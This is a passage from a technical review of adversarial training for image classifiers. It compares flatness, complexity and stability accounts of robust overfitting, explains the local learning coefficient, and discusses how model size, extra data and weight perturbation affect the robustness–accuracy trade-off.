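Limited capacity in Nakkiran's sense would raise the bound's remaining term, the robust training error, because no setting of the weights could make that error small. The flatness account concerns what the bound adds to the training error, so both accounts could be true of the same network. But the bound only helps organize the two accounts, because for deep networks it is far too loose to show which term matters. Weight norms, another common measure of capacity, also correlated only weakly with the gap across the 1,344 models Kim and colleagues studied.

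Some bounds account for robust overfitting without using flatness or network size. In *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) study the stability of training, meaning how little the trained network would change if one training example were different. They conclude that, after many training steps T, robust test accuracy declines with the attack radius ε at a rate between ε√T and εT, so four times as many steps would make the effect two to four times as large. In their theory, early stopping and stochastic weight averaging improve stability.

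Their analysis has to allow for the effect that Liu, Salzmann and colleagues identified, in which the gradient of the robust loss can jump when the weights change. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) adds that flattening the loss with respect to the input tends to make the robust loss less smooth with respect to the weights. If robustness requires a classifier that is smooth with respect to its input, as Bahmani's inequality implies, a rougher weight landscape could be a side effect. Robust networks could then be sharper than ordinary ones without being more complex.

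### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, offer a measure of complexity that comes directly from the weight landscape. Take all the weights near a minimum whose loss is within t of the minimum. As t shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks too, usually in proportion to a power of t:

$$V(t) \;\propto\; t^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc whose area is proportional to t, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is only 1/4, because the loss stays low along both axes and much more volume remains at small t. Each halving of the tolerance adds λ bits to the number needed to specify the region. A network with a lower coefficient is therefore simpler in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's sense, with a correction for directions in which the loss does not rise quadratically.

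The coefficient λ differs from flatness. For the loss ½hw², the volume is proportional to √(t/h), so changing the curvature h changes the volume but not the exponent, which is 1/2 for sharp and flat minima alike. If the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, λ is always half the number of weights, however large the curvature. The coefficient reflects how many directions are truly flat, while the measures of Stutz and colleagues and most others in this field reflect how steep the remaining directions are.

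The coefficient λ also avoids the rescaling objection, because Lau and colleagues prove that it does not change under a smooth, reversible change of coordinates. In the earlier two-weight example, λ is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the curvatures are very different.

In practice, Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient from the average rise in loss at nearby weights, which brings it close to average-case flatness again:

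$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_w[L(w)] - L(w^*)\Big)$$

Here n is the number of training examples and w* is the trained network. The nearby weights come from a random search that favours low loss, whereas Stutz and colleagues drew theirs without regard to loss. With 50,000 images, an average rise in loss of 0.1 gives an estimate of about 460. According to *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), ReLU rescaling does not affect the estimate if the search adjusts its step sizes to the scale of the weights.

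For ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with standard training, higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all lowered the coefficient and raised test accuracy. Lau and colleagues did not study adversarial training, and the only work that appears to have applied the coefficient to it is a personal research project, *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Singular Learning Theory*. Its aim was to compare the coefficient with robustness, based on the intuition that simpler models are more robust, which is the reverse of Nakkiran's hypothesis.

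Such a measurement could test both accounts. The complexity explanation suggests that robust networks should have a higher coefficient than ordinary ones, and the memorization account suggests that the coefficient should rise further as robust overfitting sets in. But the robust loss can have kinks where the worst attack changes. A loss that rises like |w| has a coefficient of 1, twice that of a quadratic loss, so the attack could raise the coefficient even if the function is no more complex. The measurement also requires a minimum of the loss, and early-stopped networks are not at one. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the local volume directly and can use the change in a network's predictions instead of its loss, which would avoid the need for a minimum.

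### Larger models, more data and stronger flattening

The accounts lead to different expectations about what should reduce the trade-off and the gap. Most of the entries in this table are inferences, because the sources rarely state their predictions in this form:

| Change | Trade-off in the data | Complexity explanation | Flatness account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Clean accuracy stays limited | Trade-off shrinks | Gap shrinks only if the model is also flatter |
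| More data | Trade-off remains | Trade-off remains if the model is too simple | Gap shrinks if the minimum becomes flatter |
| Stronger flattening | No direct effect | Harmful if it makes the model too simple | Gap shrinks |

Moderate increases in model size have helped, but less than the complexity explanation might suggest. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, replacing a ResNet-18 with a wide residual network raised the best robust accuracy of plain adversarial training by about three percentage points. Clean accuracy rose by only half a point and remained far below that of normally trained networks. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks were more robust but still overfitted.

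Adding data has had a larger effect on both clean and robust accuracy. On wide residual networks, robust self-training, which adds unlabelled images to TRADES, exceeded TRADES alone by five points in clean accuracy and by more than six under AutoAttack. The improvement in clean accuracy suggests that much of the usual trade-off on CIFAR-10 comes from a shortage of data, an explanation Nakkiran set aside. This does not conflict with the finding of Tsipras and colleagues that the trade-off appears as the training set grows, because they compared robust networks with ordinary ones, which also improve with more data.

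The leading RobustBench model, a very large network trained on synthetic images, is both more robust and more accurate on clean images than any of these. This shows that the trade-off seen in smaller models was not a fixed limit, but not how much of the improvement came from size and how much from data. The result is also consistent with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. In their example with p = 0.95, this model's clean accuracy of 93.7% would be too low for the theorem to restrict robust accuracy. Any limit set by the data might appear only closer to perfect accuracy.

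In the AWP experiments, stronger flattening narrowed the gap, as the flatness account predicts, until too large a perturbation lowered robustness on both training and test images. Under the complexity explanation, this may be because too much flattening rules out the complex functions that robustness requires. That would also fit AWP's lower clean accuracy on a ResNet-18 and its mixed effect on larger networks, which might have spare capacity. But a perturbation that only made training harder would have the same effects. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to train networks of several sizes with the same range of perturbations and check whether larger networks tolerate stronger flattening before they lose robust training accuracy.
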